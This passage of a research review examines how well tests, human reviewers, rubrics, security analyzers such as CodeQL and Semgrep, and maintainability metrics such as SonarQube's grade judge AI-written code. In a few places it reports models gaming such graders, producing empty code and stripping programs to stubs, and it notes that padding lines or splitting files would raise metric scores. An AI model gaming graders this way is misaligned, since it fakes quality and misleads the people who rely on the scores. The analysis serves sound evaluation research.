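The 68% is not a kappa. The sample contains no human patches that the projects had rejected, so it can't show how often one maintainer would accept what another had turned down. The 68% also reflects both differences between people and changes in a project's standards over time. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between that project's two maintainers, so the main design doesn't compare two maintainers' judgments of the same patch.

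METR divides the share of a model's patches that maintainers accept by the 68% baseline, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

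The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% margin is about 13 points either way. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers' strictness reduces the acceptance rates of AI and human patches by the same proportion.

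The rejections fell into three main groups: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are behavioural failures that the tests missed, so the gap only partly measures quality beyond tests. Claude Opus 4 didn't earn many more acceptances than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

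The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either a strict maintainer or a strict project.

Several conditions differed from ordinary review. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request. The models had one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later models might perform differently. The maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests and METR removed stray debugging files, both of which helped the models. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. When it checked 31 of these patches, covering 27 issues, it found one issue on which valid work had failed the tests.

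METR concludes that a benchmark score based on tests overstates how much of the models' code a project could use without changes. It does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, since better prompting or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems.

### Disagreement in ordinary review

Working reviewers also disagree when they know the project and have all its tools. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, which makes cloud software, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions in the study received both positive and negative scores. In one Qt review, one person approved a patch and another blocked it because its scope was too small. They argued for five days without agreeing, and the patch's author abandoned it a month later.

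Projects eventually merged 71% of the patches whose positive and negative scores were equally strong. When a strongly disputed patch was not merged, the reason was often external, such as release planning or someone else's work on the same problem. A grader given only the code can't account for these reasons, so it can't fully predict which patches will be merged, however accurately it assesses the code.

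Experts still differ when asked only about maintainability, which leaves the release schedule out of the question. In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020), 70 professionals rated 519 Java classes, the units that make up Java programs. At least three people rated each class, using a four-point scale to show how far they agreed that it was easy to read, clear in meaning, complex, in need of splitting up, and maintainable overall.

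In 73.4% of the 2,872 pairs of ratings, the two experts differed on at least one statement. In 17.2%, they differed by more than one point per statement on average. Two experts gave nearly opposite ratings to a class with good documentation but uninformative variable names, and either view was defensible. In 24 instances, experts gave identical answers to the four specific statements but still differed about overall maintainability.

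Schnappinger and colleagues combined the experts' ratings into a consensus, giving more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. According to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), the average expert had an F1 score of 0.88 against this consensus (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). This score slightly overstates how well the experts agreed, because each expert's own ratings helped form the consensus.

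### Narrow questions and broad ones

Agreement tends to be higher when the question is narrow. Raters who only had to say whether a program contained one particular CWE reached a kappa of 0.94, compared with 0.36 for the engineers who judged whether programs were secure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), raters sorted rejected pull requests by whether the AI agent that wrote them was at fault, with a kappa of about 0.90. This is easier than deciding whether to reject them, because the raters could consult the comments and test results from the original review.

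*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contribution rules of 12 projects into small checking programs. One checks whether the summary line of a change is longer than 71 characters. Two experienced engineers, working from written guidelines, judged whether each of 150 checkers faithfully implemented its rule. They agreed on 94% of them, but kappa was only 0.72, because they accepted most of the checkers and so would often have agreed by chance.

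Kappa falls when one answer dominates, even if raw agreement stays the same. Two raters who agree on 90% of programs have a kappa of 0.8 if each calls half the programs sound, but 0.44 if each calls 90% of them sound. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) gives this explanation for its kappas of 0.57 and 0.62 on whether a patch fixed a flaw's root cause, where raw agreement was 81% and 86%. But it attributes a kappa of 0.47, on whether one tool's patches contained unrelated changes, to real subjectivity about where a defect's scope ends.

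The studies differ in their raters and samples, so a fairer test of the pattern would keep both the same and vary the question. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) comes close to this. Two raters recorded many facts about the same set of changes and agreed closely on most of them. They agreed poorly on matters open to interpretation, such as the type of bug, and on facts that were hard to find, such as which build tools a project used. In most disagreements, the raters had described related practices from different viewpoints, and neither was necessarily wrong.

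Reviewers can disagree even when the questions are narrowly worded. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, gave two outside raters 25 pull requests, the same brief and four questions, each with the same four possible answers. One question was whether a change to a module's logic came with a unit test, a test of one small part of a program. The raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.154 overall and no higher than 0.184 on any question. On another question, one rater's answers correlated with whether the project had merged the pull request, although the brief said to ignore that.

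Reviewers can also agree on a question that sounds broad. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of patches and agreed substantially about which were easier to review. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed all the available tests. They differed visibly in how much unnecessary editing they contained, and the annotators' preferences closely followed that difference.

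Breadth therefore seems to roughly track how much each reviewer has to decide before reading the code. Someone checking for SQL injection already knows what counts as a defect, but a maintainer deciding whether to merge has to choose which faults matter, how to weigh them, and how much to assume about the rest of the project.

### What a shared rubric changes

If reviewers disagree because they apply different standards, giving them the same standard should make them agree more. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google on 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch made a previously failing test pass. Three of the researchers read each bug report and the accepted fix, wrote their own rubrics, and marked every patch valid or invalid. Their agreement was 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than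 two raters. The three disagreed about root causes, unnecessary changes and non-functional requirements, and they sometimes misread the code.

Each rater then judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric. Pairs of raters who used the same rubric had a kappa of 0.84, 0.67 or 0.53, depending on the rubric. But when Shi and colleagues compared each rater's two sets of verdicts, kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49, barely higher than it had been between different raters in the first round.

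The three raters reviewed their disagreements and wrote a template with the bug's root cause, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters used rubrics based on the template and reached a kappa of 0.66 on the same patches. These figures are fragile because, with about ten patches per bug, a single dispute over a root cause could change many verdicts. A larger set of 115 patches for 48 bugs gave a similar result. All three raters agreed on 70% of the patches, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was 0.60.

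A rubric made an even larger difference in *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), where two experts compared pairs of web pages that models had built from the same request, and could call a tie. The experts agreed on 65% of 100 pairs without a rubric, and on 92% of 50 pairs with a rubric of yes-or-no checks. Leaving out ties, they agreed on 91.3% without the rubric and 95.5% with it. So they had mostly agreed about which page was better, and the rubric mainly helped them agree about when the difference was too small to count.

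A controlled study presented in April 2026 collected more than 2,400 rubric-based ratings of AI-written code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift, covering qualities such as readability and modularity. Some raters worked from the guidelines alone, while others received feedback from an AI model tuned to the rubric. The feedback raised Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together, by up to 0.19, with the largest gains in Python and Swift. Alpha can be high even if one rater is always a point harsher than another. The researchers credit the gain to clearer guidelines. But raters who receive feedback from the same model may also move towards that model's opinions, which would make their labels a doubtful standard for testing a language-model judge.

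### Less error or one shared opinion

In the formula at the start of this section, kappa rises both when reviewers become more accurate and when their mistakes start to coincide, so kappa alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

An example rubric from Shi and colleagues mixes a correctness requirement with a style preference. The bug is a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. The rubric requires the patch to set the variable to the right default, which any sound fix must do, and to set it where the class declares the variable, which is a matter of C++ style. A patch that set the same value in the class's constructor, the code that runs when the program creates an object, could fix the bug but would fail the style requirement. Two raters who follow the rubric will both reject that patch, but they are right only if the team's preference counts as part of validity.

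A language model had drafted the rubrics for the larger set, and in 10 of 50 drafts Google's reviewers removed or loosened requirements that fitted the accepted fix too closely. Raters who shared an uncorrected draft could have agreed in rejecting good patches.

Rubrics remove some plain mistakes. Raters in the larger Google set disagreed in 34 cases, and in 15 of them someone had overlooked a written requirement. Without the rubric, those oversights would have been hard to tell from differences of opinion. Another 9 disagreements were about unnecessary changes, 8 came from ambiguity in the rubric, and only 2 were about whether the code was correct.

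*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a study from outside programming, separates agreement from accuracy more clearly. It trained two annotators to classify pairs of policy texts by a strict set of rules. The test had 30 pairs, and the strict rules and an earlier, looser procedure gave different labels for 16 of them. Training made the annotators agree more with each other, but their agreement with the earlier reference labels was low. The researchers conclude that training made the annotators converge on the strict rules but did not settle whether those rules were the right ones.

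People can come to share a standard without a written rubric. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts used the Delphi method to rank pieces of code by how easy they were to understand, revising their rankings over several rounds after seeing the group's earlier answers. Their rankings converged, though the researchers did not require consensus. In a study by Schnappinger and colleagues, raters from one company differed substantially in only 9.9% of pairs, compared with 17.2% overall. This may be because they judged more accurately, shared a house style, or had experience with the same kind of software.

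Researchers can test the accuracy of security reviews by using code with known flaws. In one experiment, thirty developers were hired to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the developers differed partly in how willing they were to report a problem. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once the researchers told them it was there. Naming a flaw in a rubric can therefore help reviewers find it. If the rubric omits the flaw, they may all miss it and agree that vulnerable code is sound.

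## Security analyzers compared with expert labels, security tests and exploits

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) checks CodeQL and Semgrep against human raters' labels for 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and revising its code along the way. Each task targets one CWE, and the raters reached a kappa of 0.94 by recording only whether each program contained that weakness.

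One rater labelled all 1,080 programs and a second labelled one program per task, so the kappa is based on 108 programs. The paper reports the kappa after describing how the raters settled their disagreements, so it may partly reflect those discussions. Even so, these labels are a more reliable standard than broad judgments of whether a program is secure.

### A correct total from wrong verdicts

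The raters found the target weakness in 39% of the programs, while Semgrep flagged 40% and CodeQL flagged 20%. Semgrep's total is close to the raters' only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. It missed about 194 of the 421 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 of the 659 sound ones.

Firouzi and Ghafari report the recall and precision of each analyzer alone and of the two when they agree. The other figures below follow from those and the 39% base rate.

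| Program counts as insecure if flagged by | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Separation | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 68% |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63% |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 69% |
| Either | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 61% |

CodeQL flags less code than the other analyzer, and a larger share of its flags are correct, but the two separate secure from insecure code almost equally well. If either were used as a reward on a scale from 0 to 1, secure code would score a little over 0.2 higher on average than insecure code.

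Calling every program secure would match 61% of the labels, so the analyzers' agreement with them is less impressive than it sounds. CodeQL improves on that baseline by about 7 percentage points and Semgrep by about 2.

The paper states that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the labels. But its recall and precision figures imply 68% and 63%, which would put CodeQL ahead of Semgrep. Rounding can explain only about a percentage point of the difference. The recall and precision are probably more reliable, since they reproduce the flagged shares of 20% and 40%.

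### What a second analyzer adds

Counting a program as vulnerable only when both analyzers flag it raises precision to 0.76, the highest in the table, but misses 70% of the vulnerable programs. Accepting a flag from either analyzer lowers precision but misses fewer vulnerable programs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, used the CodeGuard+ benchmark, which applies this either-analyzer rule with CodeQL and SonarQube.

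Neither way of combining CodeQL and Semgrep changes the separation much, because they tend to catch the same programs. If they detected vulnerabilities independently, about 18% of the vulnerable programs would be flagged by both (0.34 × 0.54). In fact 30% were flagged by both, so Semgrep caught nearly nine in ten of the vulnerable programs CodeQL caught. About 42% of the vulnerable programs passed both.

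Lunghi and colleagues noticed a similar overlap between Semgrep and Bandit, which share rules for the patterns most common in their benchmarks, such as calls to `eval` and shell commands. A second analyzer of the same kind is therefore more useful for confirming an alert than for finding what the first missed.

### Security tests and live attacks

Lunghi and colleagues compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with three other reference standards. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. BaxBench tests complete web applications by attacking them, and the study used 84 of its Python tasks. RiskyPy, the source of the worked example with 211 programs, uses a language-model judge.

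The comparison covers only working programs, so it excludes the kind of empty code that Yao and colleagues' model learned to produce. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives another example, in which a method meant to make a model's code safer removed everything except an import and a function declaration.

The separation column below is calculated from the published percentages.

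| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87% | 6% | 83% | 6% | −0.02 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 0.00 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62% | 3% | 75% | 4% | 0.02 |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 67% | 83% | 70% | 88% | 0.13 |
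| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61% | 37% | 68% | 41% | 0.11 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41% | 34% | 39% | 32% | −0.03 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 57% | 75% | 60% | 80% | 0.10 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58% | 77% | 61% | 81% | 0.10 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45% | 90% | 48% | 94% | 0.08 |

Most of the programs in SecEvalPlus are insecure, so picking programs at random would give a precision of 62% to 87%. The analyzers' precision of 75% to 83% is therefore little evidence of careful grading. They flagged only 33 of the 729 programs and raised no alert on 505 insecure ones.

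On BaxBench, the analyzers flagged 22 of the 68 DeepSeek applications that an attack broke into and 35 of the 98 that withstood the attacks. The applications that withstood the attacks were slightly more likely to be flagged, so the separation was about −0.03. With samples this small, the sampling error is about 0.15 in either direction, and it is larger after accounting for the three repeated runs of each task. The results are consistent with the flags being weak predictors of a successful attack, but not good ones.

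One Semgrep rule causes much of the trouble on BaxBench. The benchmark requires each application to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from other machines, so that the tests can reach it. The rule flags this setting, and it produced the most frequent alert. Listening on that address has no bearing on whether an application also contains a vulnerability such as an SQL injection.

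These tests and attacks can also miss flaws, so some alerts counted as false alarms may be correct, and the analyzers may be more accurate than they appear. The 0.0.0.0 alerts are probably still false alarms, because the specification requires that setting.

### Risky tasks and risky solutions

Recall is high on RiskyPy because its tasks were selected to trigger alerts, so most solutions contain something the analyzers flag. The analyzers' rules are little help in deciding whether a flagged operation is dangerous in the program where it appears.

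The same selection also lowers the separation. Adding 200 harmless programs that trigger no alerts, such as date formatters, would reduce DeepSeek's false-alarm rate on RiskyPy from 86% to 31% and raise the separation from 0.08 to 0.62. The analyzers would be no better at judging the original programs. The separation would rise because tasks like parsing an uploaded file are riskier than tasks like formatting a date.

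That knowledge helps a security team decide which of thousands of files to read first. It doesn't help compare models that attempt the same tasks, or reward the better of several attempts at one task, as GRPO does. Both uses require the analyzer to separate secure from insecure solutions to the same task. The separation of 0.22 or 0.23 in Firouzi and Ghafari's data comes from pooling 108 tasks, so some of it may also reflect differences between tasks.

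On RiskyPy, a ranking based on analyzer alerts would put the safest of the three models last. DeepSeek has the smallest share of working programs that are insecure, 45% against 57% and 58% for the two Qwen models, but the analyzers flag its programs most often. On the other two benchmarks, ranking by alerts gives the right order, though on SecEvalPlus the two Qwen models differ by only half a percentage point in flagged programs and six points in insecure ones.

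### What rules can recognise

Analyzers do best when the flaw is a recognisable call or setting. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) ran CodeQL on 567 Python snippets from seven coding tools and counted 559 vulnerabilities. Nearly half, about 263, were web applications with debug mode switched on, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Another 82 were passwords or keys written directly into the source. A rule can identify either problem regardless of what the application is for.

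Other weaknesses occur when untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. CodeQL found 66 cases in which a visitor could read or write files outside the intended directory. In one, the program added a name from the web address to `images/` and returned the file at that location, so a request containing `../../etc/passwd` could fetch a system file. CodeQL raised no alert on another tool's solution to the same task, which used a library function that keeps requests inside the directory. In this case, taint analysis distinguished a bad solution from a good one, as a grader used for training needs to do.

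CodeQL found no instances of six of the 12 target weaknesses. One of the six was SQL injection, for which it has a well-established query, but its queries did not cover three of the others. Morkonda and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to look for the same six weaknesses, and it reported 436 cases, 51 of them SQL injections.

Counting all 436 as CodeQL's misses would be wrong, because GPT-4o's reports had no independent reference standard. Some of the 51 SQL injections it reported appear to be in programs that already used parameterized queries. CodeQL may also have had too little code to trace where the input came from.

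CodeQL can miss cases of a CWE even when it has a query for that CWE. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* presents a program with an operating-system command injection that passed both CodeQL's default rules and its extended rules for that weakness.

A faulty check is harder to detect than a missing one. In one of Firouzi and Ghafari's examples, a text pattern is supposed to limit a program's redirects to pages on `example.com`. The address `https://example.com@evil.com` may get through, since a browser treats `example.com` as a login name and goes to `evil.com`. The analyzers raised no alert. To catch this flaw, a rule would have to determine which addresses the pattern accepts, not just whether the program checks them.

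Analyzers make some errors because they don't work out which values a program can produce. Sun and colleagues show a C program that writes a number between 0 and 1, with two decimal places, into a 100-character buffer. CodeQL warned of an overflow, but the text needs only five characters, including its terminator. In another program, CodeQL missed that the code used newly allocated memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded.

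A missing protection, such as the absent permission check in the search function, leaves no suspicious line for an analyzer to flag. Lunghi and colleagues also say that pattern rules cannot detect flaws in business logic or vulnerabilities that depend on runtime behaviour. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern in the code that a rule could match, which explains the recall of about 5% there.

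### Disclosed vulnerabilities in real projects

Generated snippets could be an unfair test because they lack the surrounding project that a taint analyzer needs. Researchers can avoid this problem by using vulnerabilities from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, where the project's own fix shows what was wrong.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, assembled 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They tested one Semgrep configuration and three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, an analyzer developed at Facebook. They counted a version as flagged if an analyzer raised a relevant alert anywhere in the files associated with the fix.

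| Analyzer and release year | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.12 |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.21 |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.29 |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.07 |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.18 |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.14 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.48 |

Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable versions noticeably more often than fixed ones, with a separation of 0.05. CodeQL's F1 more than doubled between 2021 and 2026, but its newest release flagged 1,356 more vulnerable versions than the oldest and also 1,376 more fixed ones. F1 ignores fixed versions that a tool correctly leaves unflagged, so it can rise just because the tool raises more alerts.

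An alert can match a label by accident, as happened with HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. CodeQL's 2024 release warned about a possible overflow in a line that adds two numbers. The fix for the vulnerability rejected an empty header and did not change that line, so the warning appeared both before and after the fix. Under the study's scoring, the first warning counts as a correct detection and the second as a false alarm, though neither was related to the vulnerability.

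When Tang and colleagues examined the sharpest drops in performance within individual projects, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts touched a line that the fix changed. They chose these cases for being extreme, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. An alert can also be correct without touching a changed line, for example if it points to where the input enters and the developers fixed the code further along.

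The near-zero separation is partly a consequence of the design. A vulnerable file and its repaired version may differ by only a few lines, so any alert about the rest of the file tends to appear in both. Some of those alerts may identify other real defects, which the labels count as false alarms. The presence of an alert is therefore almost no help in telling whether the developers have fixed a particular vulnerability, though the alerts could still be useful to a developer who reads them.

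Analyzers can also fail without reporting it. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the logs contained parsing problems or timeouts even though the run ended with a success message. A benchmark that treats a completed run without alerts as evidence of security would count the unanalyzed code as secure. Scores also depend on the analyzer's version. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues with 114 CodeQL versions and 3,993 CVEs, in which CodeQL stopped detecting 21 vulnerabilities after a version change.

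In stricter tests, an analyzer gets credit only for finding the known vulnerability itself. CodeQL's own queries found 20% of the known vulnerabilities in *QLCoder* (2025) and 38.7% in *QLPro* (2025). In *QLCoder*, they did better than the analyzers Snyk and SpotBugs. Both papers introduce systems that use language models to write better CodeQL queries or rules, so the researchers benefit if the standard ones look weak. But the standard rules missed most of the known vulnerabilities in both papers.

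### Why the false alarms occur

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) examined alerts instead of whole programs. They ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects and counted an alert as correct if its path passed through the code responsible for the known vulnerability. Of the suite's 124 queries, the ten with the most false alarms produced 19,456 of them, or about 117 per version. One query, which looks for user input in log files, accounts for 60% of that total.

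At that volume, almost every large project would fail a check that allowed no alerts. A useful grade would have to depend on which alerts a change introduced and whether each one is correct.

The researchers reviewed 500 of the false alarms, 50 from each query. In 36.6%, CodeQL had missed a check or constraint that made the operation safe, as with the home-made `plain` helper. In 29.4%, the code ran somewhere harmless, such as in a test. In 27.6%, the data came from a trusted source, such as an administrator. Most of the rest involved code that runs several tasks at once. Because each query contributed the same number of false alarms, these percentages are averages across the ten queries rather than shares of all alerts.

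So more than half of the reviewed false alarms were false because of where the code runs or who controls its input. The project's documentation may cover this, and a reviewer can often work it out, but an analyzer applying a general rule can't reliably detect it.

Sajadi and colleagues then rewrote the queries to recognise the safe patterns they had found. The new versions removed 81.8% of the reviewed false alarms but only 15.8% of everything the ten queries had reported, and they lost one of the eight correct results. Much of the improvement was specific to the projects the researchers had already read. Coding agents could do some of this adaptation. Given the new queries as templates, they removed a project's false alarm in more than half of 50 tasks, compared with 28% without the templates.

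### When the rules fit the task

Sun and colleagues obtained the most favourable result. Before using CodeQL to compare ways of making models write safer code, they checked it by hand on 40 generated programs, half of which it had flagged. Its classification was correct for 19 of the 20 flagged programs and 18 of the 20 unflagged ones, giving a precision of 95.0%, a recall of 90.5% and a separation of about 0.85.

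This recall is higher than ordinary use would give, because the sample was designed so that half of its programs were flagged. In the main test, CodeQL flagged only about 30% of the programs written by the unmodified models. At that rate, if 5% of flagged programs are sound and 10% of unflagged ones are vulnerable, as in the sample, recall is about 80%. The sample's 20 unflagged programs are too few to rule out a vulnerable share of 30%, which would put recall near 58%. Even then, the separation would be about 0.55, more than twice what either analyzer achieved on GPT-4o's programs.

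The set-up gave CodeQL several advantages. Each task targeted a known weakness, and CodeQL ran the queries for that weakness. Of its 41 rules, 12 were written for the benchmark's scenarios. Earlier researchers had inspected the queries by hand and reported two errors, which the CodeQL team fixed. The main prompts specified the packages, variables and function signatures, so the programs had a predictable form. CodeQL's rules could work much less well on code that solves a different problem or uses an unfamiliar library.

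By contrast, Lunghi and colleagues ran a fixed set of Semgrep rules on single Python files. They did not adjust the rules to the benchmarks, although dropping the rule about 0.0.0.0 would have been an obvious change for BaxBench. They left out CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line the model wrote, as some of their experiments required. CodeQL's data-flow analysis might have caught more of the vulnerabilities in BaxBench's applications, which, unlike isolated functions, show where a visitor's input enters. CodeQL would still have needed rules for the libraries those applications use.

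## Maintainability metrics compared with developers' judgments

Several tools compute a maintainability score from the source code. SonarQube's letter grade is the best known.

### From rule violations to a letter grade

Each SonarQube rule comes with an estimate of how many minutes it takes to repair a violation. Most rules use a constant or a simple formula, according to *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020). One complexity rule, for instance, charges 5 minutes plus 1 minute for every point above a threshold. SonarQube adds up the minutes for all maintainability issues, which it also calls code smells, and reports the sum as technical debt. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics*, the documentation for the 2026.5 release, defines the next step:

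debt ratio = technical debt / (30 minutes × lines of code)

The 30 minutes are the assumed time needed to write one line. A ratio of up to 5% is rated A, below 10% B, below 20% C, below 50% D, and anything higher E. Administrators can change both the assumed time and the thresholds. In SonarSource's example, 122,563 minutes of debt in 63,987 lines of code give a ratio of 6.4%, which is a B.

An A therefore allows 1.5 minutes of estimated repairs per line. A 100-line program can contain 30 issues that each take five minutes to fix and still get an A, but a five-line file is allowed only 7.5 minutes. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* shows a five-line Java class with three code smells, two about how it declares a field and one about an empty constructor. SonarQube estimates 35 minutes of repairs, so the ratio is 35 / 150, or 23.3%. The class gets a D, although human experts considered it maintainable.

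Padding improves the grade because lines of code are in the denominator. Adding 19 lines that break no rule would lower this class's ratio to 4.9% and give it an A without fixing any of its three issues. Splitting a function call's arguments over several lines adds to the line count, though comments and blank lines don't.

Copying code can also improve the ratio of debt to the assumed time for writing the program. Suppose again that three other pages each have their own copy of `find_users`. In Python, SonarQube counts a block as duplicated only if it has at least 100 tokens (names, symbols and the like) spread over at least 10 lines, and `find_users` has four lines. Unless it breaks some other rule, each copy adds 120 minutes to the assumed writing time and nothing to the debt. But the next developer to change the query must now change it in four places.

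### Complexity and composite scores

Complexity metrics count features of the code instead of rule violations. Cyclomatic complexity is 1 plus the number of conditional branches in a function, so `find_users`, which has none, scores 1. SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. Its main addition is a penalty for nesting, as Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner explain in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020). An `if` adds 1 point on its own, 2 points inside another `if`, and 3 points one level deeper. A function with three `if` statements in a row has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and a cognitive complexity of 3. Nesting each `if` inside the previous one raises the cognitive complexity to 6 but doesn't change the cyclomatic complexity.

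Composite scores combine several measurements. Microsoft's Maintainability Index uses three:

index = (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171

L is the number of lines, C is the cyclomatic complexity, and V is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators and operands. Microsoft replaces negative results with 0 and rates scores of 20 or more as good. The score depends mostly on length. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6 points even if nothing else changes, as much as adding 49 branches does.

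Code Health, a metric from the company CodeScene, is based on more recognisable design problems. For Java, it checks for 25 code smells, such as duplicated code and the "God Class", a class that does too many jobs, and combines them into a score from 1 to 10. It rates files that score at least 9 as healthy and files that score below 4 as on alert.

All of these scores tend to get worse as a file gets longer, since longer files have more branches and more room for code smells. A fair test therefore has to include a plain line count as a baseline. A metric that predicts developers' judgments no better than line count may only be measuring size.

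### Comparison with expert ratings

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* compares maintainability metrics with expert judgments on the 304 open-source Java files from the dataset by Schnappinger and colleagues. Experts had judged about 22% of these files hard to maintain. The table shows how well each measure identified them. AUC is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen hard file a worse score than a randomly chosen maintainable one, so 0.5 is chance level. The separation is derived from the published recall figures.

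| Measure | Flags a file if | Precision | Recall | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned model | it predicts "hard" | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| CodeScene Code Health | below 9 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Lines of code | above 275 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index | below 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| SonarQube repair time | at least 189 minutes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
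| SonarQube debt ratio | above 5% | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.60 |

SonarQube's default grade did worse than chance. It gave less than an A to 26% of the maintainable files but to only 12% of the hard-to-maintain ones. The experts had no objection to the file it rated worst, which has about 28 lines and 31 code smells, many about naming and the order of keywords. SonarQube's estimated repair time, which unlike the grade isn't divided by file length, did much better, though the researchers chose its 189-minute threshold because it worked best on these files.

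The line count had the same AUC as Code Health and a higher one than the average expert, at 0.83. At the thresholds in the table, Code Health identified about four more of the roughly 66 hard files. Two of the paper's three authors work for CodeScene, including its founder, and they openly report how well the line count performed. They argue that Code Health is still more useful because it shows developers what to repair. That is a good reason for a programmer to prefer it, but it matters less to someone who only needs a score.

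Several features of the dataset may make the metrics look better than they are. Schnappinger and colleagues used code metrics to choose which classes to label, and they deliberately included more extreme cases than a random sample would contain. Asking the experts whether each class needed splitting up drew attention to its size. The experts also saw one class at a time, so they couldn't notice when classes shared copied code or depended too heavily on each other.

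The hard files are also concentrated in one project. Of the 66 open-source classes that the experts' consensus rated hard, 43 come from Art of Illusion, a 3D modelling program that contributed 73 of the 304 classes. Calling every Art of Illusion class hard and every other class maintainable would give a separation of about 0.53, higher than that of the Maintainability Index or SonarQube's repair time. Some of the metrics' success could therefore reflect differences between projects. The study doesn't test whether the metrics can identify the more maintainable of two solutions to the same task.

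A line count would also be easy to exploit. A model could split a 400-line file into two arbitrary halves, both below the 275-line threshold.

### Time to understand the code

Expert ratings are still opinions, but Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested cognitive complexity against what people did when they read code. They combined data from ten earlier experiments, which covered 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations. In most tasks, participants worked out a program's output or answered questions about the program.

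| Outcome | Studies | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
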